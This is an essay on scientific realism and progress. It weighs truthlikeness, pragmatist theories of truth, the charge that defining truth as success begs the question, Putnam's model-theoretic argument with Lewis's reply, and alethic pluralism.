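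Barrett notes that quantum mechanics and relativity seem to conflict when physicists try to explain how measurements produce definite results, so the two are probably not both true as they stand. Nobody can yet say in what respects they are approximately true, since that would require the theory that corrects them. Barrett thinks that our physical knowledge consists largely of beliefs about what later theories will preserve, and that these beliefs have to be somewhat vague. For example, Galileo was wrong that the Sun stands motionless at the centre of the universe, but his claim that the Earth goes round the Sun survives in a form he would have recognised.

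The nesting of Newton's theory in Einstein's shows that the two are close, but it doesn't show that Einstein's is close to the truth. Niiniluoto's warning applies here too, because infinitely many rival theories would have Newton's as a limit. Barrett can accept this because he takes a pragmatic view like Peirce's, on which inquirers approach the truth by eliminating errors. A correspondence theorist can use Barrett's comparisons, but also needs to argue that the latest theory has removed errors rather than replaced them with new ones.

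### Wachbroit: realism without a claim about progress

Niiniluoto and Saatsi both treat progress as a relation between successive theories and the world. Wachbroit (1986), in *Progress*, argues that realists about theories need not do this. They can hold that theories represent the world without holding that a sequence of theories stands in some further relation to it, such as getting closer and closer to it. He says this view cannot conflict with the history of science.

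The two claims are separable, since someone can read every theory of light as a true or false description of the world and still deny that the series has a direction. Laudan himself accepted that theories have truth values but attacked the claim that later theories are closer to the truth. Wachbroit's position therefore protects the realist's claim about what theories mean. It gives less help with the claim about belief, because someone who says that general relativity is approximately true still has to explain why its success is better evidence than the caloric theory's success was. History also can't support a view that it could never contradict, so a realist who adopts such a view has to defend present theories on other grounds.

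### How each position reads the same record

The equations that Fresnel and Maxwell share are the best evidence for structural realism. They also count against the crudest pessimism, according to which nothing in an old theory survives except its predictions. They fit Niiniluoto's view too, but corrected laws fit it better. Van der Waals improved the ideal gas law by changing its equation, and a realist who believes only in what stays the same has difficulty calling that progress. An empiricist such as van Fraassen can accept all these cases and say that physicists kept the equations for their correct predictions.

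Explanations that science gives up without replacing support the views of Laudan and Stanford. The ether supplied something to vibrate, which explained how a wave could cross empty space. Physicists eventually stopped looking for an account of that medium rather than finding a better one, much as chemists stopped explaining why metals are alike. Realists can reply that giving up a false explanation is no loss, but only if they have independent reasons to think it false. Kuhn thought such losses were normal, and he could still count the change as progress because Maxwell's theory solved more puzzles.

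Scientists also continue to use theories they have replaced. A student who mixes a kilogram of water at 80 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C calculates a final temperature of 50 °C by assuming that the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, as if heat were a fluid. Chang sees this as a reason to keep the old system and call its statements true to some extent. Niiniluoto would call the old theory false but close enough for the purpose. According to present physics, heat is conserved when no work is done, which explains why the method works for mixing water but fails for a steam engine. This explanation favours the new theory over the old one, but an instrumentalist can also use the new theory to find the limits of the old.

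### Vickers on which claims will last

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers looks for a criterion that people can apply without hindsight. He proposes that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to call it an established fact and they form a large, international and diverse community. The criterion applies to particular claims rather than whole theories, and it suits claims like "the continents move" or "DNA is a double helix", which could survive large changes in physics.

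Vickers's criterion meets Stanford's demand for a test that scientists can apply in advance, and outsiders can use it without judging the evidence. But the ether theory might have passed it. Maxwell had no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets, and many physicists of his time would have agreed. Vickers can answer that they were a small and mostly European group, far less varied than the community his criterion requires. If only recent communities qualify, however, the criterion has a track record of only a few decades, which is short compared with the two centuries for which Newton's theory seemed secure.

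The criterion also separates claims within a single theory. Astronomers overwhelmingly agree that Mercury's perihelion advances by about 575 arcseconds a century, so this claim would probably pass. The claim that general relativity is the final account of gravity would fail, because many physicists expect to replace the theory.

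## Whether defining truth as success begs the question against realism

The no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction both concern how often successful theories are true. A philosopher who defines truth as success can dismiss that question, because successful theories are then true by definition. Kitcher considers this move in *Pragmatism and Realism* and rejects it, partly because opponents of evolution could declare that Darwin's theory does not work for them and so is not true. Realists object more generally that the definition begs the question, because it assumes the claim they dispute.

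### The charge in steps

The charge runs as follows:

1. A realist says that a theory could predict and control every observable event perfectly and still be false.
2. A pragmatist says that "true" means "successful".
3. By this definition, a perfectly successful theory is true.
4. The realist's claim is therefore a contradiction, like the claim that a bachelor could be married.
5. But whether such a theory could be false is what the two disagree about, so the pragmatist needs an independent reason for step 2 before using it against the realist.

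Newton believed in absolute space, in which every body is really either at rest or moving. Van Fraassen pointed out in 1980 that Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in this space or drifts through it at a steady 100 kilometres a second. A realist about absolute space still says that at most one of these versions is true. If truth is success, both are equally true, although they seem to contradict each other.

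If "true" is redefined as "successful", the realist can still ask, without using the word "true", whether a theory could predict everything correctly although the world is not as the theory describes it. To rule this out, the pragmatist has to make a claim about the world as well as about the word "true".

Philosophers of most schools accept Tarski's condition on truth, which implies that "There is a planet beyond Uranus" is true if and only if there is a planet beyond Uranus. If truth is defined as success, the sentence is also true if and only if people are already relying on it successfully. It follows that there is a planet beyond Uranus if and only if people are already relying on the sentence successfully. Nobody was relying on it in 1840, so there would have been no such planet then, but the definition of a word should not let us work out the number of planets.

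Haack (1976), in *The Pragmatist Theory of Truth*, similarly uses Tarski's condition against James's remark that ideas become true when people verify them. She also points out how a determined opponent could avoid the objection. Someone who thought that "true" meant "asserted in the Bible" would deny both that Warsaw was bombed in 1940 and that the sentence saying so is true. A pragmatist could likewise deny that Neptune existed in 1840. This is consistent, but James would not have wanted to say it, because he insisted that real objects exist whatever we think.

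Realists can beg the question too. Haack notes that when Moore and Russell objected that a belief could be useful and false, they were assuming some other theory of truth, presumably correspondence. A pragmatist can make the same complaint about step 1. The case of Neptune is a fair objection because both sides believe that the planet existed before anyone found it, but they share no such belief about a theory that passes every possible test.

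### Present success and lasting success

The charge is most damaging to accounts that tie truth to present success. Rorty once described truth as whatever our peers will let us get away with saying, though he later admitted the phrase was provocative. On such an account, Newton's theory was true in 1858 and stopped being true after Le Verrier published his work on Mercury.

Peirce's account is much less exposed to the charge of begging the question, because on his view a theory that works today may fail tomorrow and so be false. Kaspers (2022), in *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, notes that Peirce's notion of truth and the realist's apply to the same claims, except those that no possible evidence could settle. A follower of Peirce can therefore take both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction seriously, as arguments about whether present success is a sign of lasting success.

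| Account of truth | Can a theory that works today be false? | Can a theory that passes every possible test be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Present success | No | No |
| Chang: what people can rely on in coherent activities | It can be less true than it seems, since truth comes in degrees | No |
| Peirce: what would survive all inquiry | Yes | No |
| Correspondence | Yes | Yes |

Chang's position depends on how we read "can". If it covers only activities people already know how to perform, his account comes close to equating truth with present success. If it also covers activities nobody has yet devised, a statement may be more or less true than experience so far suggests, which brings him closer to Peirce.

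In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Wright (2000) describes the realism that Putnam attacked as allowing a theory to be false even if it is ideal by every internal and operational test. No scientist has ever had an ideal theory, so a Peircean and a realist can agree about nearly every actual case of progress, but they still disagree about what the progress consists of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the complaint that pragmatist theories are not realist enough "the fundamental objection". Chang replies that this objection ignores the pragmatist requirement that experience and realities constrain our ideas. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pragmatists let people believe what they like, but it does not address the ideal theory, which already meets every constraint that experience could impose.

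### Whether we can compare beliefs with the world

Pragmatists have offered independent reasons for giving up the correspondence theory. The most common is that nobody can step outside all their beliefs and compare them with reality itself. Kaspers reports that Douglas McDermid, in a 2006 book, found this "comparison objection" in virtually every major pragmatist. Rorty made the same point by joking that the gods may be amused to watch our predictions improve while our picture of the world gets worse. He thought that if we could never tell whether this was happening, it would be pointless to aim at an accurate picture.

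The comparison argument shows at most that we cannot check correspondence directly. Nobody will ever find out Julius Caesar's blood group, but that is no reason to think he didn't have one. To conclude that truth does not consist in correspondence, pragmatists need a further premise, Peirce's pragmatic maxim that a difference with no bearing on practice is no difference. In later work, Kaspers describes how pragmatists use the maxim to dismiss truth beyond all possible justification as "merely metaphysical". But realists reject the maxim when it is applied this widely, so the argument only replaces one disputed premise with another.

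The argument also threatens Peirce's own account, since the settled opinion is no easier to recognise than the truth.

In an ordinary sense, people do compare beliefs with things. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge can open the door and look. According to Haack, Peirce held from about 1890 that we perceive real things directly, and Dewey complained that his opponents had made reality remote and inaccessible. If they were right about perception, the comparison argument applies only to things nobody can observe. Van Fraassen already recommends agnosticism about such things, without changing the meaning of "true".

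Rorty eventually conceded part of the point. Misak quotes Rorty's reply to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, in which he admits that he was wrong to move from criticising definitions of truth as accurate representation to denying that "true statements get things right".

Putnam and other recent pragmatists add that there is no single way the world is for beliefs to match. In one of Putnam's examples, a world contains three particles. Someone who counts only particles says that it contains three objects. Someone who also counts every combination of particles as an object says seven (2³ − 1). Putnam thought that there was no fact about which answer is really right. A realist can agree, because the two people mean different things by "object". Once either explains what they are counting, the right answer depends only on what the world contains, and five would be wrong either way. The example shows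 that people choose how to describe the world, which Niiniluoto also accepts, but not that they choose which descriptions are correct.

### Haack on definitions and tests

Critics of pragmatism say that it confuses success, which is a test of truth, with truth itself. Haack replies that this criticism is misdirected, because the pragmatists deliberately rejected the distinction. By their maxim, the meaning of "true" is the difference it makes whether a belief is true. Anyone who calls this a confusion has to show what is wrong with that theory of meaning.

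This is a fair reply to the charge of confusion, but it does not answer the charge of begging the question. A realist who thinks a theory could pass every test and still be false already believes that "true" means more than passing every test. The pragmatist theory of meaning contradicts this, so the realist will want a separate argument for that theory.

Haack finds a difficulty within pragmatism. Peirce was a fallibilist and thought people could reach the truth without knowing that they had. If so, there is a gap between being true and passing any test we can carry out, which his theory of meaning was supposed to close. Haack thinks this is why Peirce appealed to a reality independent of what anyone believes. But she finds that he had trouble establishing more than a reality independent of what any individual believes, which could still depend on what the scientific community would believe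 in the long run.

James avoided appealing to an inaccessible reality, but he then had trouble with truths that nobody ever verifies. He was unwilling to deny that such truths exist, and compared a truth that nobody thinks of to a coat that fits although nobody has tried it on. The comparison favours the realist, since whether a coat fits depends on its shape and the wearer's, and trying it on is only how people find out.

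Haack concludes that James contradicted himself by saying both that truths exist before anyone verifies them and that the body of truth grows as people verify more. This is a serious problem for an account of progress, because verifying a belief adds to the truth if the body of truth grows, but adds only to what people know if the truths were already there. In the second case, progress is the growth of knowledge, much as Bird says.

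### Elucidating truth without defining it

Misak avoids step 2 of the charge because she explains what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true, rather than defining truth. Much of her account is compatible with realism. A realist who asserts that the Earth is round also expects the claim to survive further tests.

Ramsey, on whom Misak draws, gives an example that further supports the realist. People who believe in hell avoid whatever they think would send them there. This may save them if hell exists, but otherwise they have only missed chances to enjoy themselves, so the belief's usefulness depends on whether hell exists. Ramsey thought talk of correspondence was legitimate and sometimes convenient, though he denied that it was an analysis of truth.

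Pragmatists come back into conflict with realism if they add that there is nothing more to truth than these commitments. Misak has written that if we could no longer improve on a belief, there would be "no point in withholding the title 'true' from it". A realist can agree that nobody would have a reason to withhold the title and still think that the belief might be wrong. So Misak disagrees with the realist only if she means that such a belief could not be false, rather than just that we should call it true.

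Haack's later work suggests that even the early pragmatists can be read as consistent with realism. Lane (2020) reports that in 1978 she held that Peirce, James and Dewey all assumed that a belief is true because it corresponds to reality, and that its truth shows when it survives tests. On this reading they did not define truth as success, so they did not beg the question. But this reading does not fit James's remark that truth is simply a collective name for processes of verification.

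The elucidation makes it harder to give a pragmatist measure of progress. If truth consists in surviving tests, beliefs that would survive more tests are truer. If survival is only what we expect of a true belief, then it is evidence of truth, and a community whose beliefs survive more tests has made estimated progress. To say what real progress is, Misak would have to add something, perhaps a measure of truthlikeness like Niiniluoto's. She could also measure progress by the survival of beliefs without claiming that this is progress in truth.

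### Whether pragmatists and realists answer different questions

Another defence uses Kirkham's division of theories of truth into projects. If pragmatists explain how we judge statements and what we do when we call them true, while realists explain what makes statements true, then neither side begs the question against the other, because their theories address different problems.

If pragmatism is only an account of how to judge truth, it no longer conflicts with realism. Such an account, however good, cannot show that a perfectly tested theory must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many pragmatists go further and regard the search for what makes statements true as misguided. They may be right, but that view does conflict with realism, so they need to argue for it.

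The defence also affects Chang more than Laudan. It would make a growth in coherent practices a sign that scientists have found more truth, whereas Chang treats the two as the same thing. He would have to give up only the claim that every such growth is a gain in truth. He could still call it progress because people value what the practices let them do, just as Laudan calls solving more problems progress.

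### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

In the late 1970s Putnam argued that the realist's possibility makes no sense, without starting from a pragmatist definition of truth. He used model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences can be true of collections of objects. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to them, that makes every sentence of the theory true. The argument runs as follows:

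1. Take an ideal theory, one that is consistent, agrees with every possible observation and meets every other standard that scientists have, such as simplicity. The realist says that even this theory might be false.
2. Suppose that the theory requires infinitely many objects and that the world contains infinitely many things. A theorem of logic then guarantees that the theory has a model with exactly as many objects as the world has things.
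3. Pair each object in the model with one thing in the world. Let each word of the theory apply to the things whose partners it applied to in the model.
4. On this assignment, every sentence of the theory is true of the world.
5. We can choose the assignment so that it also fits every observation, because the theory does.
6. Nothing in the way we use the theory excludes this assignment, since our use consists of observations and standards that the theory already meets.
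7. The ideal theory is therefore true, and it makes no sense to say that it might be false.

A small example shows how easy step 4 is. Suppose a theory says that a region contains three hidden particles, that exactly two of them are charged and that exactly one of the charged ones is heavy. In fact, none of the three is charged. But if we number the particles 1, 2 and 3, and interpret "charged" as applying only to particles 1 and 2 and "heavy" only to particle 1, everything the theory says is true.

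The natural reply is that "charged" does not mean "being particle 1 or particle 2". Most realists would say that a causal connection ties the word to charge. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. We can add "Words refer to what causes us to use them" to the ideal theory, and then find an assignment for "refer" and "cause" that makes the added sentence true.

In 1984 the American philosopher David Lewis replied that this objection misunderstands the realist's proposal. The realist requires the correct assignment to actually fit the causal connections between words and things, not merely to make a sentence about causes come out true. Similarly, a shop cannot obey a law against selling alcohol to people under 18 by reinterpreting "18".

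Lewis did not think that causes alone were enough to fix what words refer to. He added that some properties, such as charge, are more natural than others, such as being either particle 1 or particle 2, because they mark real similarities between things. Other things being equal, an assignment of referents is better if it gives words more natural properties. The best assignment for an ideal theory may therefore make some of its sentences false.

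Lewis's reply works as a defence. Putnam claimed that it is unintelligible to suppose an ideal theory could be false, so Lewis only had to describe a coherent way for the world to fix what words refer to. He did not have to prove that natural properties exist or explain how to recognise them. A realist who wants to estimate truthlikeness does have to do this, which is the difficulty Miller's weather vocabulary raised.

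Even if Putnam's argument succeeded, it would give little basis for measuring progress. By the same reasoning, if either version of Newton's theory fitted all observations, both would be true, the one with the solar system at rest and the one with it drifting. Truth would then add nothing to agreement with observation and scientists' other standards, so getting closer to the truth could not be a further kind of progress. Putnam later changed his mind about truth, but that does not refute the argument.

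### Dasgupta on the authority of truth

In 2025 the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta offered another argument meant to avoid assuming pragmatism. He grants that our sentences may correspond to the world but asks why this should make them correct. Many relations link words to the world. Dasgupta argues that nothing in correspondence itself makes one of these relations the standard of correctness, so truth has no authority of its own.

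The ordinary relation between words and the world links "Mercury" to Mercury and "Venus" to Venus. A swapped relation links "Mercury" to Venus and "Venus" to Mercury but is otherwise the same. General relativity adds 43 arcseconds a century to the advance of Mercury's perihelion and 8.6 to that of Venus. The sentence "Relativity adds 43 arcseconds to Mercury's advance" therefore matches the world under the ordinary relation, but under the swapped relation the matching sentence is "Relativity adds 8.6 arcseconds to Mercury's advance."

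We use "Mercury" to refer to Mercury, which explains why the ordinary relation between words and things gives our sentences their meaning. It does not yet explain why anyone ought to believe sentences that match the world by that relation. If we ought to believe them because they help us find the planet with a telescope, truth gets its authority from usefulness, as pragmatists say. A realist who wants truth to have authority regardless of anyone's purposes has to hold that one of these relations simply matters and the others do not.

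Appealing to Lewis's natural properties raises the same question again. The ordinary relation is less contrived than the swapped one, but we can still ask why matching the world in a more natural way would make a belief better. Dasgupta had already asked a similar question in 2018, about why it would be better to describe the world in terms of its natural properties.

A realist can accept much of this. People chose the metre as a unit, but they did not choose how many metres high Mount Everest is. Similarly, human purposes may explain why we hold beliefs to the standard of correspondence, while the world determines which beliefs meet it. An ideal theory could still be false by that standard. Dasgupta's argument does not beg the question against realism, but its conclusion is about the value of truth, whereas step 1 of the original charge is about whether success guarantees truth.

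The conclusion matters more for the evaluative word "progress". If truth has no authority of its own, greater truthlikeness is not in itself an improvement. Niiniluoto can answer that scientists want to know what the world is like, which is enough to make truth their goal. Similarly, nothing about San Francisco obliges a traveller to go there, but someone who wants to reach it can still get closer or further away. But Niiniluoto could not say that scientists who cared only about prediction would be making a mistake.

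### Whether the no-miracles argument is circular

Laudan and Arthur Fine accused realists of begging the question themselves. The no-miracles argument is an inference to the best explanation, the same kind of reasoning scientists use when they accept atoms because atoms best explain what they observe. Opponents of realism doubt that such inferences are a good way to establish claims about unobservable things, so Laudan saw no reason why they should accept one as an argument for realism.

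Fine compared arguing for realism with David Hilbert's early twentieth-century attempt to prove that mathematics is consistent. Hilbert wanted to use only simple methods that nobody doubted, because a proof that relied on the doubtful parts of mathematics would reassure no one. Fine thought that an argument for realism should likewise use stricter methods than the scientific reasoning it is meant to support.

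In 1999 Psillos replied by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. It is rule-circular if its conclusion implies that a rule of inference it uses is reliable. Suppose someone tests their memory by comparing what they remember of last week with their diary. They need memory even to read the diary, because they have to remember the beginning of an entry when they reach its end. But "My memory is reliable" is not one of their premises, and they could fail the test.

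Psillos holds that the no-miracles argument is circular only in this second way. Its premises are that science succeeds and that the truth of theories best explains this success. On his view, people can gain a justified belief by using a reliable rule without first proving it reliable. Anyone who demanded such a proof for every rule could not defend even deductive logic, since the defence would have to use deduction.

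The distinction is sound, but a rule-circular argument can support a bad rule. For example, gamblers who always expect the opposite of what has happened so far could use that rule to conclude that, because it has nearly always failed, it will succeed next time. Psillos can answer that their belief is unjustified because the rule is unreliable. By the same standard, the no-miracles argument justifies belief in realism only if inference to the best explanation is reliable, which is what an opponent doubts. The argument may strengthen the position of someone who already trusts this kind of inference, but it gives van Fraassen no reason to trust it.

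Psillos might add that everybody uses the rule in daily life. Van Fraassen considered the case of someone who hears scratching in the wall at night, finds cheese missing and concludes that there is a mouse. He argued that such cases also fit a more cautious rule, which is to believe only that the best explanation is right about observable things. Since a mouse is observable, both rules lead to the same conclusion. Their results differ only for unobservable things such as electrons, so everyday examples like this one can't show which rule is better.

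Kitcher tries to avoid circularity by relying only on methods that "anti-realists rightly accept". His Galilean strategy starts from successes we can check by looking. This answers Fine's demand better than Psillos's distinction does, because opponents of realism accept these starting cases. But as Magnus's criticism shows, they can still refuse to extend the result to things nobody can observe.

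Pragmatists could use Psillos's distinction too. They could treat the pragmatic maxim as a rule of inference instead of making "Truth is success" a premise. By this rule, there is no difference between a theory that passes every possible test and a true one. Their argument would then be no more premise-circular than the realist's, though it would not persuade a realist who rejects the rule.

Neither rule is clearly better as common ground. Both sides infer that unobserved mice exist, and both may agree that the two versions of Newton's theory differ only in words. But realists can reach the conclusion about Newton's theory without redefining truth. They can reject absolute rest because the best theories since Einstein do not need it.

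### Pluralism about truth

Some philosophers hope to keep both notions of truth by applying each to different subjects. On the pluralism that Misak criticises, truth can be correspondence in science and superassertibility in ethics or comedy. This does not settle the dispute about scientific progress, because it accepts everything the realist wanted to say about science.

Misak has three objections to such views:

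- Inquirers may need different methods for different subjects, but this is no reason to multiply concepts of truth.
- Pluralists have to explain what the properties are that make ethical, mathematical or causal statements true, which calls for an elaborate account of what exists.
- Once correspondence is one of the options, it looks like the only real truth, and the others look like the best we can do without it.

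The third objection is the most relevant here. A realist could accept everything pluralists say about ethics and still conclude that ethical statements are justified but not strictly true. Misak's single concept of truth leaves open whether an ideal scientific theory could be false.

Pluralists could instead apply different accounts of truth to different parts of science. *Alethic Pluralism and the Role of Reference in the Metaphysics of Truth* proposes that truth is correspondence where reference helps to explain it, and only coherence elsewhere. This might make statements about planets true by correspondence but leave open whether statements about spacetime are true in the same way. To decide, we would have to know whether "spacetime" refers to something, which is what realists and their opponents disagree about.

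Scientific arguments also combine statements from different subjects. A calculation of Mercury's orbit uses mathematical statements, which many pluralists regard as true by coherence with axioms, and physical statements, which they regard as true by correspondence. A valid argument is supposed to carry truth from its premises to its conclusion, so the premises seem to need a kind of truth they share. Christine Tappolet raised this problem in 1997. Pluralists can reply that all true statements have a general property of truth in different ways, but this brings back the question of what truth is.

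Kaspers offers pragmatists a pluralism based on their own principles. Price argues that the norm of truth gives people a reason to resolve their disagreements, and Kaspers argues that belief in correspondence gives scientists a further reason. Suppose two incompatible theories seem equally good. Scientists who accept correspondence know that at most one is true, so they cannot reasonably give either a probability above one half. Pragmatists who think each theory may be true within its own conceptual scheme can remain 90% confident of the one they prefer. Kaspers concludes that pragmatism encourages overconfident scientists to be stubborn.

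Kaspers then argues that pragmatists cannot dismiss the belief in correspondence as a useful fiction, because they should not accept that a belief is useful in this way while denying that it is correct. He concludes that they should accept that truth is correspondence in science, though not in matters of taste. He still treats the pragmatist notion of truth as more fundamental, since it provides the reason for accepting correspondence.

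This argument does not beg the question against pragmatists, because it uses only premises that they accept. Its weakest point is the claim about scientists' behaviour, for which Kaspers gives no measurements. Peirce could also resist the argument. He thought inquirers must assume that enough investigation would decide between any two rival theories, and people who assume this have a reason to keep arguing. Kaspers finds the assumption implausible.

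Realists may welcome Kaspers's conclusion that truth in science is correspondence, but not the reason for it, which is that this is a useful thing for scientists to believe. If stubborn scientists turned out to make more discoveries, that reason would disappear, but a realist thinks the truth about gravity would still depend on gravity alone.
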